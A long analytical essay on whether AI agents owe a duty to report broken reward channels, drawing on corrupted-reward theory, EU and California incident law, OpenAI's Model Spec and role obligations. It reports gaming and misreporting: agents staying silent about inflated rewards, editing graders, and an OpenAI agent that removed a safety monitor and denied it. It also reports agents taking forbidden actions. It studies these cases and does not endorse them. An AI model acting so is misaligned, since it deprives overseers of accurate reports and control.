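O'Keefe argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) that the law today imposes duties on persons, and that AI agents are not persons. Saying that AI agents should follow the law is therefore like saying that cows should, because no laws apply to either.

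*Law-Following AI* proposes making AI agents what O'Keefe and colleagues call legal actors. For an entity to be a legal actor, the law must treat some actions as the entity's own and impose duties on it. Legal persons also have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that rights and duties can be separated, since the law already protects young children, people in comas and even rivers while imposing few or no duties on them. An AI agent that was only a legal actor would have duties but no rights. They acknowledge that the historical example of this is enslaved people, and they reject it as a model. They also acknowledge that it may prove hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical study of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for a closer precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality.

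One objection is that AI systems are tools, and that after a stabbing we blame the stabber and not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. But we could just as well require manufacturers to make knives that retract, and then a knife that failed to retract would be defective, but it wouldn't have breached any duty. So the example shows that we can reasonably want the knife to retract, but not whether the duty belongs to the knife or to its maker.

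O'Keefe and colleagues want both AI agents and the people behind them to have duties. Critics worry that talk of an agent's duties draws attention away from those people, but under this proposal developers and users would have their own obligation to make sure that their agents follow the law. O'Keefe adds a practical reason for giving the agent a duty too. The rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work applies only when the employee has committed a wrong. If the robot had no duty to report the fog, its owner couldn't be liable for its silence under this rule, but might still be liable for their own carelessness.

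A simpler alternative, which O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, is to say that an AI agent has broken the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This would not require changing what kinds of thing the law recognises. O'Keefe objects that AI agents will increasingly do things no human could, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memory, and that the approach fails for laws that apply only to AI. A law requiring an agent to report damage to its own reward channel would be one of these, because people don't have reward channels. The closest human case may be an employee who notices that the payroll system is paying too much and says nothing.

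The Fictive Approach also seems too weak for McGrath's account, which counts an omission as a cause only if a standard is in force. The fact that a human would have had a duty doesn't put a standard in force for the robot.

### Who has to report under current law

The European Union's AI Act places a duty to report serious incidents on the providers of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73, which the European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces with its amendments, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for certain other incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* includes the Act's definition of a provider, which covers people, companies, public authorities and other bodies that build an AI system,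 or have someone build it for them, and bring it to market or into use under their own name. The AI system is the product, not the provider, so the duty does not fall on it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists clear accountability for providers and, to some extent, users as one aim of the duty.

Article 73 probably doesn't bind many firms yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the amending law on EUR-Lex doesn't list the article's chapter among those it postpones. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU laws regulate. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and until those dates few systems would seem to count as high-risk. *Article 55* of the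 Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

California's SB 53 requires a "frontier developer" to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above a certain size. The reporting duty took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

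A report under SB 53 can be about an AI model's own behaviour. One kind of critical safety incident occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent's silence about a broken grader wouldn't normally qualify, because silence is hardly a deceptive technique and a few undeserved passes don't make catastrophe more likely. The other kinds of incident involve death, injury or very large losses. This list is narrow enough that even conspicuous misbehaviour can fall outside it, and Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a hack involving OpenAI wasn't covered.

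These rules may expand. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, California's governor asked state agencies for recommendations on broadening incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

Under current law in both places, a robot that stays silent breaches no legal duty. The firms' duties matter to the robot indirectly, because a firm has to report only what it knows about, and an agent's message may be how the firm finds out. That is a reason to build agents that report faults, and an agent built that way would then be supposed, by an artefact standard, to report them.

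### Whether the robot can tell

It seems unfair to say that the robot ought to have reported the fog if it had no way of noticing. How much it can notice from its reward alone is the subject of a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on corrupted reward. They measure an agent's performance by its regret:

regret = true reward of the best possible behaviour − true reward of the agent's behaviour

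Here the best possible behaviour is that of an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. For example, a robot works ten shifts, each in room A or room B, and observes a reward of 1 for every shift in A and 0 for every shift in B. These observations are accurate in one possible world, but in another the channel reverses them, so a shift in A is really worth 0 and a shift in B is really worth 1. Both worlds produce the same observations, so the robot will behave the same way in both. If it spends *k* shifts in A, its true reward is *k* in the accurate world and 10 − *k* in the reversed one.

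The best behaviour would earn 10 in either world, so the robot's regret is 10 − *k* in one world and *k* in the other. These add up to 10, so whatever the robot does, its regret in at least one world is at least 5, half the maximum of 10. Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent, because every world can be paired with another that looks the same to the agent but where behaviour that does well in the first does badly.

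An agent can aim at true reward and still not know that its observed reward is false. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent of this kind, which uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. They simplify the problem by assuming that some states are certainly free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. In some cases, this agent still does nearly as badly as possible, just like an agent that maximizes observed reward. If *n* states might be corrupt, its average regret per step in these cases approaches 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 when *n* is ten.

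An agent needs information from elsewhere to detect an inflated reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns what a situation is worth only while it is in that situation, so it has nothing to check the reward against. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative decoupled feedback, where the agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, a person might carefully evaluate a situation that the agent is no longer in. If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state when it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 1, observing from three states is enough, because at most one can give a false reward and the other two will agree on the true one.

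The robot's brushes do a similar job. When they disagree with the camera, the robot can tell that something is wrong, which is all it needs to report a fault, but it can't yet tell which of the two is faulty. If someone tests the brushes every morning, the robot can trust them and conclude that the camera is faulty. It could also identify the faulty part with a third, independent dirt sensor, as long as no more than one of the three is faulty.

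A robot without brushes sees a score of 10 and has nothing to compare it with. The score may have jumped from 3 overnight, but that is a clue only if the robot can assume that floors don't suddenly become clean, and it can't assume this under the theorem's conditions. So it would be unreasonable to say that it had a duty to report the fog.

But a robot whose brushes have broken is still supposed to catch camera faults if its makers included the brushes for that purpose, just as an alarm clock with a flat battery is still supposed to ring. On McGrath's account, its failure to report the fault would be a cause of the false reward. Yet it is no more able to notice the fog than a robot built without brushes, and blaming it would be just as odd. Inability therefore counts against a moral duty much more clearly than against an artefact standard.

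Noticing is also not enough if the report can't get through. Clarke discusses a case in which John sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John isn't responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. Suppose the robot notices the fog but sends no report, unaware that the network is down. Its silence made no difference to the false scores, because a report would not have got through, but one could still criticise it for not trying.

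In a second version there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have stopped him from deciding to help. The monitor never has to step in. Clarke thinks John can be responsible in this case, even though he couldn't have saved the child. By analogy, a hidden program that would have blocked any decision to report doesn't excuse a robot that never came close to making one. Whether an obstacle excuses the robot seems to depend on whether it explains the silence or would have defeated the report once sent.

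### Reporting a fault and repairing it

A robot that notices the mismatch could report it or try to fix it. It is much harder to make fixing it a duty, because that means altering the channel, which rules against reward tampering exist to prevent. A robot required both to repair the camera and to leave it alone would break a rule whatever it did. So a duty to maintain the channel makes sense only where someone has given the robot authority to change it. Reporting leaves the channel unchanged and lets someone else decide what to do.

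There are good reasons for withholding that authority. Suppose the lens is clear and the floor is spotless, but the brushes register dirt that isn't there. If the robot reports the mismatch, it wastes some of the technician's time, but if it adjusts the scoring program to match the brushes' readings, it turns a correct 10 into a false 3 and creates a corruption of 7 a shift. People may also take a while to discover the mistake, since they rely on those scores to see how the robot is doing.

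Even a correct repair is hard to tell from cheating. A coding agent that fixes a broken grader has to edit the grader or its tests, and LEGO-RL treats edits to test files as a failure on the agent's side. Someone would have to examine the edit to find out whether it was honest, which takes about as much work as reading a report and making the edit themselves.

An owner can, however, give the robot only narrow authority. Wiping a lens that turns out to be clean does no harm, so the owner could make the robot responsible for wiping the lens and still forbid it to touch the scoring program. The owner could also let it mark doubtful scores, so that nobody trains on them until a person has checked them.

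The AI Act puts reporting first even for firms, which have all the authority they need over their own systems. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The same concern applies to the camera, because once the robot has wiped the lens, a technician can no longer see that fog caused the high scores and may not know which scores to discard.

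Reporting can influence the channel too. If a robot reports every fault that lowers its score and none that raise it, people will repair only the faults that lower it. The robot's scores would then drift upwards even if every report were true. A duty to report therefore has to include faults that raise the agent's score, like the fog.

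## Duties written by the designer

The most direct way to give the robot a duty to report faults is for its designer to write one. The designer states that the robot should send a message whenever its brushes and the camera disagree. The statement has to reach the robot, through training or through instructions it receives while running, and the robot has to be able to comply. Each of these steps can fail, but if they all succeed and the robot still stays silent about the fog, its inaction falls short of the standard the designer set.

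Some developers of advanced AI models publish statements of this kind. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version appeared on 8 May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the eighth version with the one from August. The document covers the GPT models that people use through ChatGPT or that other companies build into their products. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the eighth version, OpenAI explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A fogged lens may well be such a situation.

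### What the Model Spec asks for

Every principle in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The levels also determine which of two conflicting instructions wins, but who can override a principle matters more for a written duty. Nobody can override a root principle in a conversation. OpenAI can vary system-level rules, for example according to the user's age. Developers who build on the models can override developer-level principles, and users can override user-level ones if they do so explicitly. Guidelines are the weakest, since context alone can override them. For example, a user's request that the model speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025, October version).

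The October 2026 version adds a root principle on supporting human oversight and correction. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must remain corrigible, meaning that it never puts its own judgment above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it, even when it feels sure. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or stop it. It must not hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, and this extends to people's control over future models. It should report signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour through a legitimate channel where one exists. The August version already ruled out trying to escape shutdown but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight.

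Mowshowitz (2026), in his review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the reporting part more broadly, to mean that GPT should flag any evidence of misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) or of compromised oversight. He was happy to see the new section.

Whether this covers the fogged camera depends on which description is more accurate. Suppose the robot runs on a GPT model and its owner uses the camera's scores to judge and train it. The owner can no longer see how well the robot cleans, so it seems fair to call the oversight compromised. "Compromised" can suggest interference, as with a compromised password, but the owner loses the same information whether a vandal or the weather fogged the lens. Under Mowshowitz's summary, then, the robot should probably report the fog.

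A fogged lens is harder to count as "dangerous or hidden behaviour", because it isn't behaviour. It isn't misalignment either, although it may cause some. If five shifts of top scores teach the robot to skip the corners, the robot would have something to report about itself, but the false scores would already have changed its behaviour. The ban on hiding information doesn't clearly require the robot to report the fog. A robot that says the camera works when asked has falsified something, but if nobody asks and it doesn't mention the fog, it has arguably hidden nothing.

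The coding agent with the broken grader is a clearer case, since the grader, which passes everything, is part of how a developer evaluates a model. Under another new root-level rule, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, so it can't use the excuse that the task is only an exercise. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects rather than all effects. The rule is also harder to apply to omissions, because keeping quiet about a grader may not be an action with side effects.

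OpenAI also demoted an older principle, "Control and communicate side effects", from root level, where it was in August, to user level, so a user can now override it explicitly. OpenAI expanded the guidance at the same time, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). GPT now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm others beyond what social norms allow. The demotion made Mowshowitz sad, though he reports that Opus, an Anthropic model, saw no functional change, given what users could already do.

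The demotion affects any duty to report that rests on this principle. Undeserved passes could count as a side effect of submitting code to a broken grader, and a good agent would mention them. But a user can now cancel that duty by writing "return only the code, and never mind side effects." The same instruction wouldn't cancel a duty that rests on the oversight principle, because that principle is at root level. So anyone arguing that the agent should have reported the passes has to say which principle required it.

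Most root-level rules couldn't require a report. OpenAI described them in 2025 as mostly prohibitive, and a robot can comply with nearly every prohibition by doing nothing. If it just keeps sweeping the floor, for example, it isn't evading monitoring. Silence violates only a positive requirement, such as the one to flag compromised oversight. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also told the model to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. This is sensible for repairs, because a robot that can't tell whether wiping the lens would support oversight or interfere with it should leave the lens alone. But the same default would also excuse the robot for not reporting the problem.

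A designer who writes a duty to report also needs to indicate when to report, because false reward builds up while the robot waits. If the duty is only to raise concerns, a report after the third shift might count as either compliance or a breach.

### From the page to the model

A model doesn't acquire a duty just because its designer publishes it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its primary audience is humans rather than the model. Some of the Spec isn't addressed to the model at all. Its opening section gives OpenAI's own aims, including benefiting humanity, which the company says it doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI had written only that it wants accurate reward signals, that too would be the company's aim, not GPT's duty.

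An instruction addressed to the model gives an agent a duty only if it guides how the designers make the agent, but training may still fail to teach it to a particular agent that has the duty. An alarm clock whose bell the factory forgot to fit is still supposed to ring, because its design includes a bell. If the design never included a bell and only the advertisement mentions one, the buyer has a complaint against the company, but the clock isn't faulty.

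OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, so a model can malfunction by falling short of it. The company usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. A model whose training ended in August 2026, before the oversight principle existed, doesn't malfunction by failing to report compromised oversight in November, unless its developers were already working towards that principle. OpenAI could still place the principle in the instructions that the model receives while running. It could also apply the principle to the old model as a rule of a practice, much as a change to the rules of chess applies to older chess programs. The old model could then break the rule, but it would have a good excuse because it was trained before the rule existed.

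OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't yet fully match the document. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation that comes up in use. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for reasons the designers didn't intend, and then go wrong in new situations.

Inadvertent teaching is an especially awkward problem for a duty to report broken reward channels, because reward is one of the main ways to teach a model to honour a duty, and here the reward comes through the broken channel. Every time the robot says nothing and receives a 10, training strengthens whatever led it to say nothing. So the duty is likely to be weakest in agents that have spent a long time with undetected faults, whose reports people need most.

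The agent must also be able to comply, which means noticing the fault and having somewhere to report it. Under the new principle, it should raise concerns through legitimate channels where these exist, so a model without one seems to have no duty under that clause. For example, a coding agent's only output may be a file that a program reads and no person opens. Its duty to report a broken grader would then depend on whether its developer has built a way to report it.

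A related limit applies to wishful specifications. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas argue in *Technical Functions* (2010) that people can ascribe a function to an artefact only if they can justify believing that it has the corresponding capacity. A designer who writes "this robot detects fog" but gives it no sensor except the camera itself can't justify that belief, so the robot doesn't malfunction when it misses the fog. A robot whose brushes break after a year is different, because its designers had good reason to think it could compare the two readings.

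### When text, code and intention disagree

People use the word "specification" for at least three things: the published text, the reward function as coded, and what the designer wanted but never wrote down. In the hall, the text might read "report any disagreement between the brushes and the camera". The code rewards the robot with whatever score the camera gives. The designer's unstated aim is a clean floor and scores that people can rely on. Nobody has to choose between these until the lens fogs and they require different behavior.

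| | Silent for all five shifts | Reports after the first shift, lens clean from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as coded | 5 × 10 = 50 | 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 |
| True reward | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Published text | Breach | Compliance |
| Designer's intention | People rely on four more false scores | People soon have accurate scores again |

Under the coded reward, the robot earns 28 more over the five shifts by staying silent than by reporting. A designer could add a bonus for accurate reports, but a robot that maximizes its total reward would earn more by reporting only if the bonus exceeded 28. With a bonus of 5, the robot earns 27 if it reports and 50 if it stays silent.

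The true reward is the same in both columns, because the camera was meant to measure dirt and the floor is equally clean whether or not the robot sends a message. Repairing the reward function therefore wouldn't produce a duty to report. Even a robot that pursued true reward would gain nothing by reporting unless the false scores later made it clean worse. The duty has to come from the text or from the designer's intention.

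The coded reward shapes the robot, but it shouldn't set the standard for what the robot is supposed to do, because then a program could never contain a bug. Whatever the code rewarded would be the robot's job, so if fog on the lens produced reward, the job would change from cleaning the floor to keeping the lens foggy.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with its users. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) recounts that this behaviour was contrary to OpenAI's Model Spec and that OpenAI traced it to how it had weighted its feedback signals. OpenAI treated the behaviour as a mistake even though training had rewarded it. The company says it regards training that teaches behaviour inconsistent with the Model Spec as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the document. When it changes the document,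 it presumably does so to match its view of what it wanted all along.

Ahmed and colleagues found a case where the Model Spec's wording seems to conflict with its intention. Under a statement on preventing imminent harm, the model was to disclaim expertise, suggest safety precautions, and give only generic advice. When models responded to an emergency with CPR instructions, the study's AI judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think OpenAI worded the statement badly and the judges applied its narrow wording at the expense of its spirit, since CPR would help prevent the harm.

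The text in the hall could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the brushes and the camera often disagree slightly when the floor is wet. A robot that follows its text exactly and reports every disagreement would then defeat the text's purpose, because it would send 400 messages a night and the technician would stop reading them, including one about fog.

Under the Model Spec, GPT should consider both the letter and the spirit of instructions. The new version adds that GPT should consider how people might respond to relevant information or further reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. On this approach, an unstated intention can give the robot a reason to mention the fog affecting its camera even if nobody wrote a rule about cameras, but it can't authorise the robot to alter the scoring program just because the robot thinks the owner would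 have agreed.

An unstated intention is nevertheless a shaky basis for a duty, because a designer can claim one after the event. There may be good evidence for it. If the designer paid extra for brushes that register dirt and connected them to a message system, it is reasonable to infer what they were for. Without such evidence, a text published in advance is much more reliable. OpenAI gives as one reason for publishing the Model Spec that outsiders can then distinguish a model's mistakes from what the company intended. (Designers might also write duties in order to shift blame onto their machines, which is a separate problem.)

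### Whether a robot could have the function of exploiting the fog

So far the designer's plans have determined what the robot is supposed to do. An influential alternative is that a thing's function comes from the process that selected it. Ruth Millikan gave this view its best-known form in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which explains why there are hearts now. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this isn't their function because it doesn't explain why they exist. A thing can rarely perform its function in this sense. For example, sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although hardly any of them do.

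Training by reward is also a kind of selection, so the view has an uncomfortable consequence. A developer might try out many versions of the robot in a hall where the lens fogs over in every trial, and keep copying the highest-scoring ones. Versions that report the fog get their lens cleaned and go back to scoring 3 a shift, while silent versions keep scoring 10. After enough rounds only silent robots remain, and they are silent because silence raised the scores of the versions they were copied from. If selection determines function, this silence seems to have the function of keeping the false scores coming, and the occasional robot that reports the fog would be malfunctioning.

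A defender of ordinary duties can point out that the robot in the original example doesn't have this history. Its lens was clear when it learned to clean, and the fog came later. It was not selected for staying silent in fog, so on Millikan's view exploiting fog is not one of its functions. The problem arises only where the corruption was present during training, as with broken graders in training environments, or lasts long enough afterwards to reshape a robot that is still learning.

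But a clear lens may not solve the problem. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by letting only the smallest fall through its holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, one could say that training selects robots that clean, but selects them for scoring high. Then, even if the camera had never failed, the robot's function would be to score high, and the fog would be an easy way to fulfil it.

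Millikan has an answer to this sort of objection. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, including a lead pellet. But frogs survived because the things they caught were usually food, so catching food is part of why frogs still snap, and a frog that swallows a pellet hasn't done what its snapping is for. Similarly, the robot with the clear lens scored high by cleaning, so when it gets a 10 in the fog without cleaning, it hasn't done what its habits are for. This answer doesn't extend to robots that developers trained in the fog, because a false 10 strengthens a robot's habits exactly as much as a true one, whereas no line of frogs could live on pellets.

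It is better to accept that those robots have two functions. Millikan allows that artefacts can also derive functions from their makers' intentions, so her view allows both. The fog-trained robot has the function of staying silent by one standard and of reporting by the other. Such conflicts are familiar in biology. A cuckoo chick's begging call has the function of getting food from a warbler, whose feeding behaviour has the function of raising warblers.

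On McGrath's account, the conflict doesn't change whether the robot's silence counts as a cause, because the silence still falls short of the designer's standard. Selection does explain why the robot is silent, which bears on whether to blame the robot or whoever trained it in a foggy hall.

### How far models follow what their makers write

If a test found that the robot reports 30 out of every 100 camera faults, the robot would still have the duty in all 100 cases and would be breaching it in 70. A perfect record wouldn't prove that its designer had written a duty, because the robot might report every fault to get its brushes cleaned when the technician visits. Measurements of adherence are still useful because they indicate how often a written duty affects the model's behaviour.

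Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report OpenAI's own measurements. They wrote 596 prompts, with help from AI models, to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what compliance means in that case. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

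GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82%, and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, the highest figure. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%, so the improvement levelled off. Some of the earlier rise comes from testing old models against a text that has changed since OpenAI trained them. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

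For a duty to report faults, the larger limitation is the choice of prompts, which cover simple, everyday text exchanges. OpenAI uses other internal methods to measure behaviour in agentic settings, where a model carries out tasks with tools, as a coding agent with a broken grader does. The evaluation also dates from March 2026, so it couldn't test the oversight principle that OpenAI added in October.

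In SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in a developer's guidelines, the model being tested answered them, and a judge decided whether each answer complied. Their main measure is whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own guidelines when the same model acts as judge. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64.

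This is meant as a minimum standard, since a model should at least approve of its own answers. But a model that misunderstands a statement when answering may misunderstand it the same way when judging, and so appear consistent. Ahmed and colleagues found that three different judges gave similar average scores, which is somewhat reassuring. The opposite error occurs in the CPR case, where the judges' verdicts make models look worse than they are.

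*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* found fewer violations in newer models. It used an automated auditor to put models through adversarial scenarios, then checked the apparent violations against the relevant text. The violation rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the rate on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models fell from 15.0% for Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The worst violation by a GPT model also became less severe, from 10 out of 10 to 7. These rates aren't comparable with those of Guo and Wolfe, who count a mediocre answer as non-compliant even if it breaks no firm rule. This probably helps explain why GPT-4o fails 28% of the time in their study but 11.7% of the time in this one.

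Agents that take actions have a more uneven record of compliance than models that only answer questions. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested 16 models in scenarios where each developer's usage policy prohibited some of the possible actions. All 16 took prohibited actions, at rates from 2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3, and nine did so in most runs. However, a usage policy isn't a specification of the model. OpenAI, for example, describes its usage policies as expectations for how people should use its products. An agent that does something the policy forbids may therefore have helped its user breach a duty without breaching one of its own.

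None of these figures measures how often a model volunteers that its reward channel is broken. Gomez's experiment with defective checkers comes closer than any of them. At least one known failure is closely related. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the new version of its rulebook, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

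Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they get their models to follow a specification and report how far they succeed. To test adherence to the oversight principle, a developer could plant a known fault in a reward channel, give the model a working way to report it, and count the reports. If a model trained under the new text reported no more faults than one trained before it, that would suggest that the new text hadn't yet affected the model's behavior, but it wouldn't show that the model had no duty to report.

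## Duties that come with a role

A night guard who smells gas is supposed to tell someone, even if the guard's contract doesn't mention gas leaks, because a guard is there to keep the building safe. An AI agent could have duties of this kind too. If reporting faults is part of the cleaning robot's role, it may be supposed to report a fogged lens even if nobody wrote that down.

The philosopher Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defines a role as a set of rights and duties that an institution organises around a social function. Bus driver, sister and citizen are all roles in this sense. A role obligation is a moral requirement that attaches to a role. On this account, the role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the role itself makes it binding. So we can work out the guard's duty from what guards are for, even though nobody spelled it out.

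According to PhilPeople's summary of the paper, Hardimon denies that role obligations are comprehensive and transparent, or roughly, that people can easily read all their duties off their roles. Not everything a role demands is a moral duty. Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, doubts that soldiers' obligation to wear their uniforms is a moral one. The role of a Nazi concentration camp commandant seemed to involve killing as many people as possible, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains, other people's expectation that he do this gave him no moral duty to do it.

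### Roles that nobody accepted

People choose some roles, such as bus driver, and have others, such as sister, without choosing them. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, a role that someone has accepted binds them much as a contract does, but it is doubtful whether an unaccepted role binds anyone. Hardimon thinks unaccepted roles can bind if they are "reflectively acceptable", which means that when we step back and ask whether people ought to occupy them, we judge them to be meaningful, rational or good.

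Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replies that a version of the standard view is standard because it is true. In its simplest form, the view is that institutional obligations have moral force only if we freely took them on.

A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia supports the objection. Some neighbours start a reading group and declare that everyone on the west side of town is a member, with a duty to attend meetings and recommend books. The group is perfectly fair and its aims are good, but it is hard to believe that a resident who never joined does anything wrong by staying at home. So even a worthwhile role does not necessarily bind the people others have put in it.

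But acceptance may explain less than it seems to. Taylor (2013), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that requiring voluntary acceptance causes trouble even for roles people choose, because taking on a role is not enough like making a promise. A new technician, for example, agrees to take the job but doesn't choose its duties and may not know half of them. If those duties bind the technician anyway, agreement can't be the only reason.

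### How criminal law finds a duty to act

Criminal courts in England and the United States need a more definite answer, because they generally don't punish people for failing to prevent harm unless those people had a duty to prevent it. The D.C. Circuit's *Jones v. United States* (1962) contains a much-cited list of where such a duty can come from:

- a statute that requires someone to care for another person
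- a relationship, such as that of parent and child
- a contract to provide care
- voluntarily taking on the care of a helpless person and keeping them where others can't help.

More recent lists of duties to act are longer. *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability* (Babcock, 2025) includes the duties of landowners, of people who must control someone else's conduct, and of people who created the danger.

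Mary Jones had taken in two small children of a family friend. The younger died of malnutrition at ten months, weighing less than eight pounds when about fourteen would have been normal. The mother had agreed to pay Jones for the older child's care, but they seem to have made no specific agreement about money for the younger. A jury convicted Jones of involuntary manslaughter. The appeal court thought there was enough evidence of neglect to put to a jury, but reversed the conviction because the trial judge hadn't told the jurors that they could convict only if they found Jones had a legal duty to feed the child.

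In the English case *R v Pittwood* (1902), the duty came from a contract. Pittwood was employed to look after a gate where a road crossed a railway. He failed to close it, and a train hit a horse and cart, killing the driver. The jury found Pittwood guilty of manslaughter, even though his contract was with his employer and the driver had no part in it. Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren’t Special*, says the keeper has the duty "because I am the person employed to do it". A duty owed to an employer can therefore make someone answerable for harm to strangers. If a hospital uses the robot's scores to decide which wards are safe, patients are in a similar position to the driver.

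In *R v Dytham* (1979), a police officer stood about thirty yards away and did nothing while a group of men beat and kicked a man to death outside a club. When the noise had died down, he drove away, saying, according to two witnesses, that he was due off duty. At his trial for misconduct in public office, he argued that the offence required a wrongful act rather than a failure to act. The appeal court disagreed and upheld his conviction because he was charged with deliberately neglecting his duty.

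This offence still requires that the person neglected a duty "wilfully", as *R v Luke Jacob Pearce* (2025) confirms. By that standard, a robot resembles the officer if it saw the mismatch and kept sweeping, but not if it never noticed the mismatch.

The prosecution didn't have to show that the officer could have saved the man's life. For a manslaughter charge, it must show that the failure contributed to the death. In 2025, the Court of Appeal described how a trial judge threw out one charge because the evidence couldn't show that any breach of the defendant's duty of care had contributed substantially to a man's death. Whether someone breached a duty is therefore a separate legal question from whether the breach caused harm. Someone who had a duty to report the fog might breach it even if a report would have changed nothing.

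Parliament may soon replace the offence for which the officer was convicted. According to JUSTICE's *Public Office Bill*, the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* would create new offences, including one for public office holders who intentionally or recklessly cause critical harm, or a significant risk of it, by breaching a duty to prevent it. The bill had not become law by late October 2026, when PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) appeared. The bill would also require public authorities to adopt codes of conduct. The UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2026) state that each code should explain what candour means for a person's specific role and how staff can report suspected breaches. Such a code would put in writing some of what people must now work out from their roles.

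### Worker, custodian or inspector

A robot can't commit any of these offences, but the cases are a reason to ask what job it has. An AI agent could have at least three roles involving a reward channel. It could be a worker whose work is assessed through the channel, a custodian who looks after the equipment, or an inspector who uses the channel to check another agent's results.

Suppose the owner puts the robot in charge of the hall's equipment, including the camera. A custodian's job is to keep the equipment working, so a fogged lens is its responsibility. If it has no authority to touch the lens, it should still tell someone who has. Greasley discusses the legal scholar Andrew Simester's example of a factory safety technician who either carelessly fails to switch on a safety device or switches it off by mistake. It seems to matter very little which of these happened. Similarly, if a custodian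 knows the lens is foggy and leaves it that way, we would probably criticise it almost as much as if it had carelessly fogged the lens itself.

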